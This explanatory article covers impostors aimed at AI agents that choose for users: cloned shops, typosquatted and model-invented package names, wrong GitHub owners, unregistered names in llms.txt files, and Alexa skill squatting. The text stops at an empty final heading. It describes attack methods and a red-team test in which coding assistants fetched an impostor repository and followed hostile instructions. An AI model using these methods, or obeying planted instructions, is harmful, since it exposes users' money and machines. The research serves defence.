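# Impostors that target AI agents choosing on a user's behalf

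## What is an impostor aimed at an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes actions for a user, such as browsing websites, buying goods, installing software or calling outside services. Most of this work involves choosing among things that strangers have put on the internet. An impostor is an item that an attacker passes off as genuine, or as coming from a legitimate supplier, so that the agent will choose it. It can be a shop, a product, a software package or a tool that agents use. The item doesn't have to fool people, since they may never see it.

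Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a black handbag from Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and bag retailer. The agent searches the web and finds a copy of the retailer's shop with the same name and photographs but somewhat lower prices. If it chooses the copy, it types the user's address and card number into a form that a criminal controls. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* that ChatGPT turned up a clone of this retailer's shop. According to TechSpot, the company had gone into administration in January 2026 and the retailer Next had absorbed it, so there was no longer an official site, though customers were probably still searching for one. An agent comparing the results would have had no genuine shop to compare with the copy, and should have gone back to the user and explained that the shop had closed.

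### How an agent chooses

The agent first interprets the request, turning "a black handbag from this shop" into a brand, a colour, perhaps a price limit, and a set of search terms. This interpretation can go wrong even without an attacker. In the fall of 2026, the card company Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask.

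Next the agent looks for candidates. It searches the web or a marketplace for a handbag, and often searches a registry for software. A registry is a public directory where developers publish packages, tools or skills. If the request already contains an exact name or web address, the agent may skip the search and go straight to that item or page.

The agent then reads what it has found, which varies with the kind of item. A shop has web pages, while a tool, an outside function the agent can call to do something like send an email or look up a flight, has little more than a name, a short description and a list of inputs. Many tools reach the agent through an MCP server, a program that offers tools using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads to do a particular kind of task. In each case, the item's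 publisher also writes the description the agent uses to judge it.

Agents then compare the options, but they do not treat them evenly. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) collects evidence on how a product's position in a list affects whether agents choose it. In one benchmark, the model Claude Sonnet 4 bought from the top half of the listings 77% of the time, and two rival models of the same generation behaved similarly. The pattern persisted when plain text replaced the visual shop. In another test, shopping agents favoured the first proposal to arrive so strongly that responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did.

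Finally, the agent pays, installs the package or calls the tool. How much say the user keeps varies by service. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes assistance, in which the AI draws up a shortlist and the user picks from it, from delegation, in which the AI picks and the user only approves the purchase. Amazon's Rufus began by offering shortlists, while Meta's Muse can research products and buy them once the user consents. The paper's economic model assumes that a delegated agent has access to every product, knows what the consumer wants and always selects the best product for them, an assumption that an impostor is meant to make false.

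### Hard cases for the definition

To meet the definition, someone must misrepresent what the item is or who is behind it, and must do so to get the item chosen. Several familiar practices meet only one of these conditions.

A labelled advertisement is not an impostor, because the advertiser has not lied about who is selling. The advertiser has only paid for a better position, which may well influence an agent's choice. If an advertisement leads to a cloned shop, the shop is the impostor and the advertisement only brings the agent to it.

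A listing that a seller has honestly written to appeal to agents, with keywords and phrasing that language models respond to, also doesn't count as an impostor, and there is some reason to think it shouldn't. Affonso simulated a market with six sellers of differing quality, a platform that ranks them, and a shopping agent represented by a formula with measured biases built in. When the sellers learned to tune their descriptions while the platform kept ranking by quality, consumers ended up 9.6% better off, because the better sellers had larger margins to spend on tuning. When the platform also learned, and began selling its top positions to the highest bidders, consumers ended up 37.1% worse off. This suggests that persuasive writing harms consumers when it is combined with a bad ranking. However, the simulated agent is only a formula, and every seller in the simulation delivers a real product,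 unlike a cloned shop.

A cheap imitation of a brand-name bag, sold as "in the style of" the original, is not an impostor either, though it may infringe a trademark. If an agent buys it and tells the user it bought the original, the agent has made a mistake, but the seller has not misled it. If the seller removes the words "in the style of" and puts the original maker's name on the label, the bag becomes a counterfeit, which meets both parts of the definition. Counterfeits matter because they can be sold on a genuine marketplace, where an agent that checks the site's address will find nothing wrong with it.

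A hidden instruction on a genuine page is a different kind of attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. An impostor relies on a false identity, so it can succeed even against an agent that follows its user's instructions exactly. An attacker can combine the two by putting hidden instructions on a cloned page.

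The hardest case to classify is a genuine tool that an attacker has taken over, for instance by stealing the developer's password and publishing a new version. The tool still has its real name, its real account and years of honest history. If an agent picks the tool after the theft, it counts as an impostor, because the new version does not come from the supplier it appears to come from. If the user already had the tool and it updates automatically, the attacker is exploiting a choice made before the theft, which is better described as a compromise of the supply chain. If the developer sells the tool to a new owner who openly takes over the account and then turns the tool against its users, the supplier is dishonest but its identity is not false. The harm to the user may be the same in all three cases, but the defences differ, because checking a name or address does not detect an attacker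 who controls the real one.

### What delegation changes

Fake shops are as old as online shopping, but impostors aimed at AI agents are new partly because of what agents read. A person looks at the rendered page, while an agent may also read the underlying code, the text attached to images, structured product data and the descriptions of tools, which few users ever open. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page on the Black Friday and Cyber Monday season from a company that screens orders for online merchants, advises shops to supply this kind of machine-readable material because agents pick products from what they can read. The advice is sensible, but fraudsters can use the same method equally well to get their own listings picked.

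The user, meanwhile, may see only a chat message that the bag is on its way. Odd spelling, a strange returns policy or a payment page that looks slightly off can warn users only if they are looking. Asking the user to approve the purchase helps less if the user approves a summary that the agent wrote after accepting the fake.

Human shoppers differ from one another, so a trick that fools one may not fool another. Affonso argues that when millions of people delegate to the same AI system, their separate judgements collapse into "a single predictable target". An attacker can also use the same system to test versions of a fake privately until one works, before targeting any victims, which isn't possible with human customers.

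A fake that works on one model may fail on another, because different models resemble each other far less than copies of one model do. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test with 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips, in which nine models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time overall, but Claude Opus never did. These differences protect the market less than the number of models suggests, because a few models place most of the orders. In the last week of November 2026, xAI's Grok placed 19% of the agent orders that Forter saw and ChatGPT placed 18%, while Meta's Muse placed 53%, so a fake tuned to Muse alone would suit about half of that market.

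The other qualification is that an agent can do some things better than a person. It can compare a web address with the correct one character by character, on every purchase, without getting bored or rushing. It can look up when someone registered the address, or check the price at thirty other shops. People comparing products also tend to give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, and Guo and colleagues model delegation as a way to avoid this. Whether a given agent does these things depends on how its developers built it and what the user asked for.

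### How much buying agents do

Published figures on "AI shopping" mix very different activities. More than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). On Forter's network of merchants, agents placed 197 times as many orders between November 26 and 30, 2026 as in the previous year's peak season, which implies that they placed very few the year before. Their average order was $218, against $98 for purchases that people made directly.

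The more widely quoted numbers concern people who follow a link from a chatbot and then do the buying themselves. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that such visits to US shops rose 91% in a year. These shoppers can also land on a fake that an AI has recommended, but they at least see the page. According to Wahba, 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% so far trust it to handle the transaction.

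Some agents check out through a commerce protocol, in which the shop hands its checkout to the agent, and they can buy only from shops that support the protocol. Others fill in the forms on the shop's ordinary pages, as a customer would. A cloned shop that supports no protocol can take money only from this second group, which now places most of the agent orders on Forter's network. The group's share of those orders rose from 15% in the week of September 7, 2026, to 80% in the week of November 23, and Muse arrived in between.

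### The probability that an attack succeeds

An impostor has to get through three stages, and the chance of getting through all of them is a product:

P(success) = P(found) × P(chosen, if found) × P(acted on, if chosen)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A cloned handbag shop turns up in 10% of the searches that agents make for the brand. Agents choose it in 20% of those searches and complete the payment in 50% of those cases. In the rest, the user objects or the card company blocks the charge. The clone therefore gets paid in 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 1% of requests, so out of 50,000 requests, 500 users lose their money. That number falls to 250 if the search engine shows the clone half as often, or if users and card companies together let through half as many payments.

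The middle term depends most on the agent itself. Affonso models it with a formula economists commonly use for choices among rival products. Each product gets a score, U = αq − βp + B, where q is quality, p is price, α and β are the weights the agent gives them, and B is the sum of the agent's biases, such as a bonus for being near the top of the list. The chance of choosing a product is proportional to e raised to the power U. If six products have equal scores, each has a chance of about 17%. Adding 1 to the score of one of them raises its chance to about 35%. An honest seller has to pay for higher quality or a lower price, but the owner of a cloned shop never has to deliver the goods and can claim whatever quality and price score best, short of a bargain so good that it looks suspicious. A high rank makes the agent more likely both to come across the fake and to prefer it.

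The formula also helps readers see which part of the risk an experiment measures. Researchers usually put the fake in front of the agent, which sets P(found) to 1. If the agent then picks the fake in 60% of trials, that attack success rate estimates P(chosen, if found), but not how often an agent would encounter such a fake in ordinary use. Some studies also skip the choice by starting the agent on a scam site. They report a deception rate, which is how often the agent completes the harmful final action, and this measures only the last term.

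An attacker can register a wrong name in advance, such as a misspelled web address or a software package name that a coding agent asks for but that does not exist. An agent that uses the wrong name goes straight to the attacker's item and has no rivals to compare it with, so P(chosen, if found) is close to 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the wrong name comes up in 2% of requests and the agent completes the installation 90% of the time. The attack then succeeds in 0.02 × 1 × 0.90 = 1.8% of requests. That is nearly twice the rate of the cloned handbag shop, although agents encounter the wrong name only a fifth as often as the shop, and the attacker did not need a persuasive description or a high ranking.

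## How do attackers exploit names that people mistype and models invent?

People mistype names, speech software transcribes them incorrectly, and language models make them up. Attackers register such names in advance, which security researchers call squatting, or typosquatting when the name is a likely misspelling or close variant of a known one. The practice began with web addresses, which cost a few dollars a year and go to whoever registers them first.

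### Misspelt web addresses

A squatter imitating the handbag retailer Russell & Bromley can drop a letter and register "russelandbromley". They can also add a word, as in "russellandbromley-sale", which leaves the brand name intact and suggests a page of discounts. Or they can replace the m with an r and an n, which together look like an m, to get "russellandbrornley".

Agents rarely mistype, but they copy their users' spelling and follow links, so addresses with typos, lookalike characters or added words can still reach them. Lookalike characters mainly fool human readers, and software that compares two addresses character by character detects them immediately. Added words are harder to detect because nothing in the address is misspelt and real companies do run sales on such addresses.

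Moore and Edelman (2010), in *Measuring the Perpetrators and Funders of Typosquatting*, estimated that at least 938,000 squatted addresses targeted the 3,264 most popular .com sites. About 80% of the roughly 285,000 they visited made money from advertisements, often for the site the visitor had wanted. Most squatters at that time were therefore not stealing from visitors. Kintis and colleagues (2017), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, searched 468 billion records of address lookups for addresses that added words to brand names. Almost 60% of the abusive addresses they found had lasted more than 1,000 days.

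Companies can buy the wrong names themselves, but they do so sparingly. Of the largest US companies in the Fortune 500, 447 together hold 19,523 such defensive registrations, and almost 200 of those 447 hold fewer than ten each.

### Misspelt software packages

Developers publish packages of reusable code in registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. To install a package, a developer types a command containing its name. If the name is wrong and somebody has published a package under it, the command fetches that package instead. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

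A mistyped package name is more dangerous than a mistyped web address. A fake login page works only if the visitor enters a password, while a malicious package can run code during installation with the developer's access.

Tschacher tested typosquatting in 2016 for a thesis at the University of Hamburg. He uploaded harmless packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, under names close to those of popular packages. Each package sent back a report when it ran, and he received reports from more than 17,000 internet addresses. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits him with the first measurement of typosquatting across package registries. Criminals have since used the method widely, and researchers have catalogued thousands of such attacks on PyPI and npm.

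Attackers can exploit a name even when the developer types it correctly. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that if a company uses a private package and an outsider publishes a public one under the same name, the installation software may silently fetch the public one.

### Why models invent names

A language model writes code by predicting what text is likely to come next, and it doesn't look up the packages it mentions unless it uses a search tool. When a task seems to call for an unfamiliar package, the model tends to produce a name that follows the pattern of real ones. Researchers call this package hallucination. Registering the invented names is called slopsquatting, a term Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting".

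In one of Churilov's examples, a user wants to draw a diagram of an existing database, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommends the npm package "@dbml/sql-to-dbml". The prefix "@dbml" is a namespace, the part of a package's name that identifies its owner, and it belongs to a real publisher with real packages. The recommended package doesn't exist, though the publisher might well have given such a tool that name. This name is harmless because only the owner can publish under the prefix. PyPI has no such prefixes, so anyone can usually register a made-up name there.

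The danger grows when an agent acts on a name it invented. The security company Trend Micro describes a coding agent that made up a plausible add-on for a real web framework and then tried to install it. The installation failed because the package didn't exist. If an attacker had already published a package under that name, the same command would have run the attacker's code.

An attacker can exploit an invented name only if models invent it repeatedly, because the attacker has to register it before the next user receives it. Many invented names do recur. Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models and found 104 names that all five had invented. These make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all the times a model mentioned one. Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models invent the same names. The first is that tutorials often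 refer to a package by a nickname or by the name used in code, which can differ from the name used to install it. For example, Python programs load a well-known image library as "cv2", but its package is "opencv-python". The second is that models overextend naming conventions, adding a familiar prefix to something the publisher never released separately.

To find the recurring names, an attacker can ask the models ordinary questions and count the answers. Churilov's own runs cost about $1,160.

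Some security tools compare a requested name with the names of real packages and warn if it is one character off. This works for typing errors but misses many names that models invent. Of the 104 shared names, only 54 can be turned into a registered package's name by adding, removing or changing one character. Allowing two such edits raises the matches to 81, but npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI about 857,000, so many legitimate packages are also within two edits of another. Checking whether the name is in the registry works better until an attacker registers it. After that, as Hillah and colleagues note, the registry confirms that the package exists, and a tool has to look at other evidence, such as how new the package is.

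### How often it happens

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), in which Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 distinct names, and 81% of these were each invented by only one model.

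Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with newer models and the same questions: 20,163 from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 19,806 written by a language model, split evenly between Python and JavaScript. This produced 199,840 answers. In November he checked every doubtful name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name still counted as invented if someone had created a package with that name after the model produced it. The table gives the results in percent.

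| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

Earlier versions of the paper reported rates about a quarter higher, mostly because they counted correct code like the "cv2" example as an error. GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by mentions and best by answers because it refused or returned no usable code in almost a third of cases.

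Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Spracklen and colleagues had found the opposite. Churilov guesses that JavaScript's naming conventions are more uniform, while Python mixes several styles and often gives a package and its code different names, so more wrong names look plausible.

How often models invent packages also depends on the type of question. About 5% of the packages they named were invented when they answered questions written by a model, but only 2% to 3% when the questions came from Stack Overflow. Hillah and colleagues tested six models on a standard set of everyday Python tasks and found a rate close to zero, after accounting for packages that are installed under one name and imported under another. The risk seems to come mainly from unusual requests, where neither the model nor the user knows which packages exist.

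The improvement since 2024 is also narrower than it looks. The best model in Churilov's test is no better than the best one in the baseline. The improvement is in open models, which invented names at a very high rate in 2024, and the evidence for it comes from a single large one, DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov warns that the smaller open models still in use may behave as they did in 2024. He also used old questions, which may have entered the newer models' training data and lowered their rates.

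For an attacker, a lower rate means fewer victims per registered name, but registration is free. On average, each of the 104 shared names came up about once in 7,700 answers. At that rate, such a name would appear around 130 times in the answers to a million similar coding requests, and those affected would include customers of several companies. Not every mention leads to an installation, and the registries block some of the names. Churilov sent an earlier, longer version of the list to PyPI's security team, which said outsiders could register 41 of its Python names.

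Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 distinct names that the five models invented. One package carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so between 1 and 23 of the 25 were malicious. Some of the uninspected packages may belong to researchers, or to developers who liked the name.

The list of shared names was public by mistake from April 30, 2026, until November. If attackers were hunting for such lists, they should have registered these names quickly, but somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in both groups. This shows no rush to register the published names, though the comparison is small and could only have detected a rise from 1% to about 10%.

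Counting only names registered after the test also misses older attacks. The models suggested at least 23 further names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Harmless placeholders now occupy 13 of these names on npm.

### The right project under the wrong owner

A model can also get a project's name right and its owner wrong. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, a project's address consists of an account name and a project name. Users tend to remember only the project name, so they ask an agent to download the project by that name, and the model guesses the account. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use the term "HalluSquatting" for attackers registering these wrong guesses.

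Researchers asked six models, 100 times each, for the command to download each of 15 projects. Five were famous projects from 2013 to 2018, and the models named the wrong owner in only 0.9% of answers. The other ten dated from 2025 and were then popular on GitHub. For these, the models were wrong 92.4% of the time, probably because they had seen only the older projects in training. If so, newer models will know these ten projects but fail on projects released after their training, so the problem will persist unless models look up the owner.

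An attacker can't exploit all of these errors, because the account that the model names often already belongs to somebody else. In 27% of answers on the recent projects, however, the account did not exist, so anyone could have registered it. A common guess, which all six models made, was that the owner had the same name as the project. An attacker could therefore watch GitHub's list of popular projects and register matching accounts without consulting a model.

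Web search removes most of these errors when the agent uses it. In experiments with Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a text terminal, 93.4% of addresses were right after a search and 0.9% without one. But the assistant skipped the search in about a third of runs, and small changes in the user's wording affected how often it searched. When the user said to "clone" a project, the usual term for downloading it, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21%. When the user asked the assistant to print the clone command, Gemini searched in 2% and Sonnet in 49%. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 runs on the recent projects. Search can still fail when projects share a name. For one such project, Gemini searched in every run and picked the wrong project in 55% of them.

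To test the full attack, Spira and colleagues registered one of the wrong accounts and put a harmless copy of the real project there. They added hostile instructions only on their own machine. Six coding assistants received 20 requests each per test. Windsurf fetched the impostor every time, while Cursor and GitHub's Copilot Chat did so 7 times out of 20. The full attack, in which the assistant also carried out the hostile instructions, succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials. No assistant refused because of what the files contained.

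Agent skills have a related weakness. ClawHub, a marketplace for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, lists each skill under a display title and a separate registered name, and the assistant has to work out the name from the title. In 127 of 140 attempts (91%) with 14 skills, it came up with a name that nobody had registered. The second most downloaded skill, "Skill Vetter", is a tool for vetting other skills. Four models tried to install it ten times each, and in 38 of the 40 attempts they dropped the word "skill" and requested a name that didn't exist. This is probably because ClawHub's instructions use the word so often that models treat it as filler. The researchers chose skills whose titles seemed likely to cause errors, so the 91% rate does not describe the marketplace's 56,000 skills in general.

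The companies' replies show how easily the problem can end up being no one's responsibility. GitHub said that letting people create projects under unclaimed names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the models. Anthropic and OpenAI said that their programmes for reporting security flaws do not cover what models write, and Cursor excluded it too. ClawHub agreed that the invented names are a supply-chain risk and said it was considering whether to reserve the most dangerous ones, but added that an attacker would also have to get past its security scans.

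### Login pages that don't exist

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an early test of the web addresses that models give. Researchers at the security company asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which date from April 2025, where to log in to 50 brands. They used plain questions, like those of a user who had lost a bookmark. The models gave 131 hostnames (the full names of websites), and Netcraft reports that the brands did not control 34% of them. The breakdown behind that figure counts the hostnames' 97 domains (the part of a hostname that one registers). Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

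Credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands, which Netcraft explains by saying that they appear less often in training data. This matches the pattern with new and old GitHub projects. The 34% shouldn't be taken as the rate for today's assistants, which can often search the web, but searching introduces different errors. Netcraft also found that Perplexity, an AI search engine, had offered a fake Wells Fargo login page as its top link. Perplexity had retrieved a page that a scammer had built, rather than inventing the address.

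Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a much larger test with 913 brands and two small, cheap models from 2025. About 685,000 prompts yielded 2.1 million web addresses, 37% of which did not exist. Most of these are useless to an attacker because the model had added an invented page or subdomain to an existing domain, and only the domain's owner can create those. In 10.8% of the nonexistent addresses, or about 87,600, the domain was available to register. Unit 42 also reports roughly 250,000 unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown, so the smaller number is safer to use. The prompts were designed to exploit the models' known weaknesses, such as their tendency to accept a false premise, so the rates will be lower in ordinary use.

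Unit 42 kept watching the unregistered domains, and criminals registered some of them 18 to 51 days after it had flagged them. One domain, which Unit 42 had marked as a likely target 23 days earlier, hosted a phishing kit, a ready-made set of fake login pages, that its maker had built with an AI coding assistant. This doesn't prove that the criminal got the name from a model, since a person inventing a credible address for the brand could easily choose the same one. A user whom a model sends there is at the same risk either way, and blocklists offer little protection at first because a new domain has no record of abuse.

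### Wrong names in the instructions agents read

Sometimes the model copies a wrong name from a trustworthy source. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI systems through their website, most often for software documentation. Researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 sites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that they found 120 sites, or about 2%, where the files pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered.

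The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing but contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted it, and a few dozen more followed. Downloads alone would prove little, because automated security scanners also download new packages. But the researchers recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth," said Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, adding that the people supervising them do the same.

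TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes that include typing and copying errors, packages that their owners renamed or abandoned, and documentation containing hallucinated names. Even if a model invents a name in only one answer out of thousands, the name becomes permanent once somebody publishes it in official documentation, and every agent that follows the instructions will then request it.

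These files become dangerous when a stranger claims the name, even though they contain no hidden instruction and the people who wrote them meant no harm. This may already have happened. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the study, mentions a real malicious npm package in connection with Clerk, which sells login software to developers.

Placeholder web addresses, which documentation often includes for readers to replace with real ones, cause similar trouble. The domain example.com is reserved for this purpose and nobody can buy it, but many writers make up their own placeholders, which somebody else may own. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found such domains redirecting visitors to scams. The domains appear in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 agent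 skills, though these figures don't measure visits. The redirects were also cloaked, meaning the site shows the scam to some visitors and something harmless to others, so an inspector may see nothing wrong. A person reading the skill would probably recognise the address as a placeholder, but an agent following the steps may open it.

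## What happened when voice assistants chose which app to open?

Skill squatting, also called voice squatting, is an early, well-studied case of an impostor that exploits a machine's mistakes instead of a person's. Smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo and Google Home run voice assistants, Alexa and Google Assistant, which carry out spoken commands. Outside developers extend them with voice skills, which are apps that the assistant opens when it hears their names. In 2018, years before language models began inventing package names, two groups of researchers showed that an attacker could register a skill whose name the assistant was likely to confuse with another's.

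### From a spoken request to an open skill

When somebody says "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride", the smart speaker sends the recording to Amazon's servers, where speech recognition software turns it into text. Alexa picks out "Lyft" as the invocation name, the name users say to open a skill. It finds a skill registered under that name and forwards the text of the request to the developer's server. Alexa then reads the server's reply aloud.

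Until April 2017, Alexa users had to enable a skill before using it, much as they install an app on a phone. After that, they could open a skill just by saying its name, without seeing a list of candidates, the publisher or any reviews. If Alexa opened the wrong skill, users could tell mainly from what the skill said.

Besides speech recognition, the rules for choosing among skills were a weak point. When several names fitted a request, Alexa opened the skill with the longest matching name, so "tell me funny cat facts" opened "funny cat facts" rather than "cat facts". Amazon also let different developers use the same invocation name, while Google refused exact duplicates. *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020) counted 1,260 names shared by multiple Alexa skills, and Amazon had not published how Alexa chose among skills with the same name.

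### Predicting what Alexa would mishear

Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, tested whether Alexa's errors were regular enough to exploit. From a speech archive, they took 11,460 recordings of 60 Americans reading 188 single words aloud. Ten speakers came from each of six dialect regions, half of them women and half men. The researchers built a skill that returned Alexa's transcript of whatever it heard, and they played each recording 50 times because Alexa did not always transcribe it the same way.

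Of the 572,319 transcripts, 68.9% were correct. Alexa got 9% of the words wrong every time, mostly short ones like "coal" and "bean". Single words are harder to recognise than sentences because they lack context, so Alexa probably did better in everyday use.

The researchers called an error systematic, rather than random, if Alexa misheard the word more than 50% of the time and more than 50% of those errors were the same wrong word. Alexa always misheard "boil", for example, and in 94.3% of cases it wrote "Boyle". It also always misheard "unadvised", but in 147 different ways, so a squatter would have no obvious name to register. Of the 188 words, 24 had systematic errors. Eight of these errors involved words that sound identical, such as "sail" and "sale". In ten, the two words differed by a single phoneme, or unit of sound, as "wet" and "what" do. A few made no sense to a human ear, such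 as "no" for "mill".

A squatter needs these errors to recur with new speakers and to happen when Alexa is opening a skill, so Kumar and colleagues randomly split the speakers into two groups of 30. The first group's recordings yielded 27 words with predictable errors. For each word, the researchers created a pair of skills, such as "Coal" and "Call", in Amazon's private developer environment. They then used the second group's recordings to ask for the first skill in each pair, five times per speaker.

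The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 words (92.6%), but the success rate varied widely by word. Requests for "Coal" and "Sell" went to the wrong skill every time. The attack worked more than half the time for 18 words, and the simple average of all 27 rates was 59%. "Boil" had looked like an ideal target but never went to "Boyle", and the researchers could not explain why. "Loud" never went to "Louder" because Alexa took "louder" as a command to turn up the volume.

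An attacker may not have recordings of the name they want to imitate, particularly if it is an invented brand name. Kumar and colleagues got around this by working out which sounds Alexa tended to confuse. If Alexa transcribes "luck" as "lock", it may also transcribe "duck" as "dock". The researchers predicted errors for 12,869 words outside the original set, tested the predictions with recordings from a pronunciation website, and found the predicted error for 3,606 words, or 28%. Using the same method, they marked 16,836 of the 23,238 skill names in Amazon's store, or 72.5%, as possible targets. An attacker could use these predictions to choose which names to try, but with a hit rate of 28%, many of the attempts would fail.

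The researchers also tried targeting particular groups, an attack they called spear skill squatting. Alexa transcribed 71.9% of women's recordings correctly and 66.6% of men's, and some words caused systematic errors in only one region or one gender. In developer tests, 8 of 11 regional attacks and 10 of 12 gender-based ones worked significantly better on the intended group than on speakers in general. When speakers from the Mid-Atlantic region asked for "Fade", Alexa opened "Feed" 59.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for all speakers. Each region had only ten speakers, so a few unusual voices could have shifted these results. If the effect is real, a squatter could target a regional bank's customers without being noticed by a reviewer elsewhere in the country, for whom Alexa would open the genuine skill.

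Kumar and colleagues never published a squatting skill, so they did not show that any real customer would reach one. In a test of what an attacker could gain, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) report that whenever a skill called "Am X" existed, Alexa opened it instead of the genuine American Express skill, "Amex". The fake could then send the user's phone a login page that looked almost the same as the real one. The attack still depended on the user typing in a password.

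### Names that capture polite requests

Squatting can work even when Alexa hears the user correctly. Zhang, Mi and colleagues point out in *Dangerous Skills* (2019) that a squatter can imitate the bank Capital One with the name "capital won", which sounds the same, or with "capital one please". A customer who says "Alexa, open Capital One please" then gets the fake, because its name is the longest match.

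The researchers surveyed 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers to find out how people phrase such requests. More than 85% said they had used natural phrasing such as "open Sleep Sounds please". Because a list of answers can lead people to tick too many, the researchers also asked the owners for examples in their own words. In these examples, half of the Amazon users and 41% of the Google users included "please" at least once. About 28% of all respondents said they had opened a skill they didn't intend to.

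The researchers then tested the names of 100 real skills on each assistant, using computer-generated voices and 20 human speakers. When requests began with "open", Alexa misheard 23% of the computer-generated ones and Google misheard 7%. With human speakers, the error rates rose to about 58% and 11%. On average, Alexa got 45 of the 100 names wrong both times a speaker said them. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018), had only five speakers and put this average at 31, so the result depends a good deal on who is talking.

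Most of these errors do no harm by themselves, because Alexa usually still opens the right skill if no other skill has the misheard name. That changes once an attacker registers the misheard name. Zhang and colleagues chose names that the assistants had misheard every time a computer-generated voice said them. They created test skills under the misheard versions and repeated the requests. The fake opened in 108 of 170 attempts on Alexa and 30 of 55 on Google. One request for "Florida snake quiz" opened "Florida state quiz".

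Longer names worked even better on Alexa. The researchers chose ten skills on each assistant and named a fake for each by adding a common word to the real name. The table shows how many of the ten fakes opened when a computer-generated voice said the longer phrase.

| Change to the genuine name | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "please" added at the end | 10 | 0 |
| "my" added at the start | 7 | 0 |
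| "the" added at the start | 10 | 0 |
| "app" added at the end | 10 | 10 |
| "plese" added at the end | not tested | 10 |
| "mai" added at the start | not tested | 10 |

Google seems to have filtered out names containing suspicious words. The misspelt versions got past the filter and still matched what users said, because the words sound the same.

### Skills that pretend to hand over or close

A malicious skill can also deceive users after it has opened, an attack Zhang and colleagues call voice masquerading. While a skill is running, it receives almost everything the user says, including commands meant for the assistant. If the user asks for a different skill, the malicious one can pretend to hand over and then impersonate the one requested. About a quarter of the people surveyed had tried to switch skills while one was running, which neither assistant allowed.

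A skill can also pretend to close. When an Alexa user said "stop", Alexa passed the command to the skill and relied on it to end the session. A malicious skill could say goodbye and keep listening silently. Alexa closed the skill itself only when the user said "exit", but 91% of the Alexa users surveyed used "stop" and 14% used "exit". The speaker's light stays on while the speaker is listening, but 78% of respondents did not rely mainly on the light to tell that a skill had ended.

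Google marked the start of a skill with a special sound and a spoken phrase. The researchers recorded both and had their own skill play them, and participants couldn't tell the difference.

### A trial with real customers

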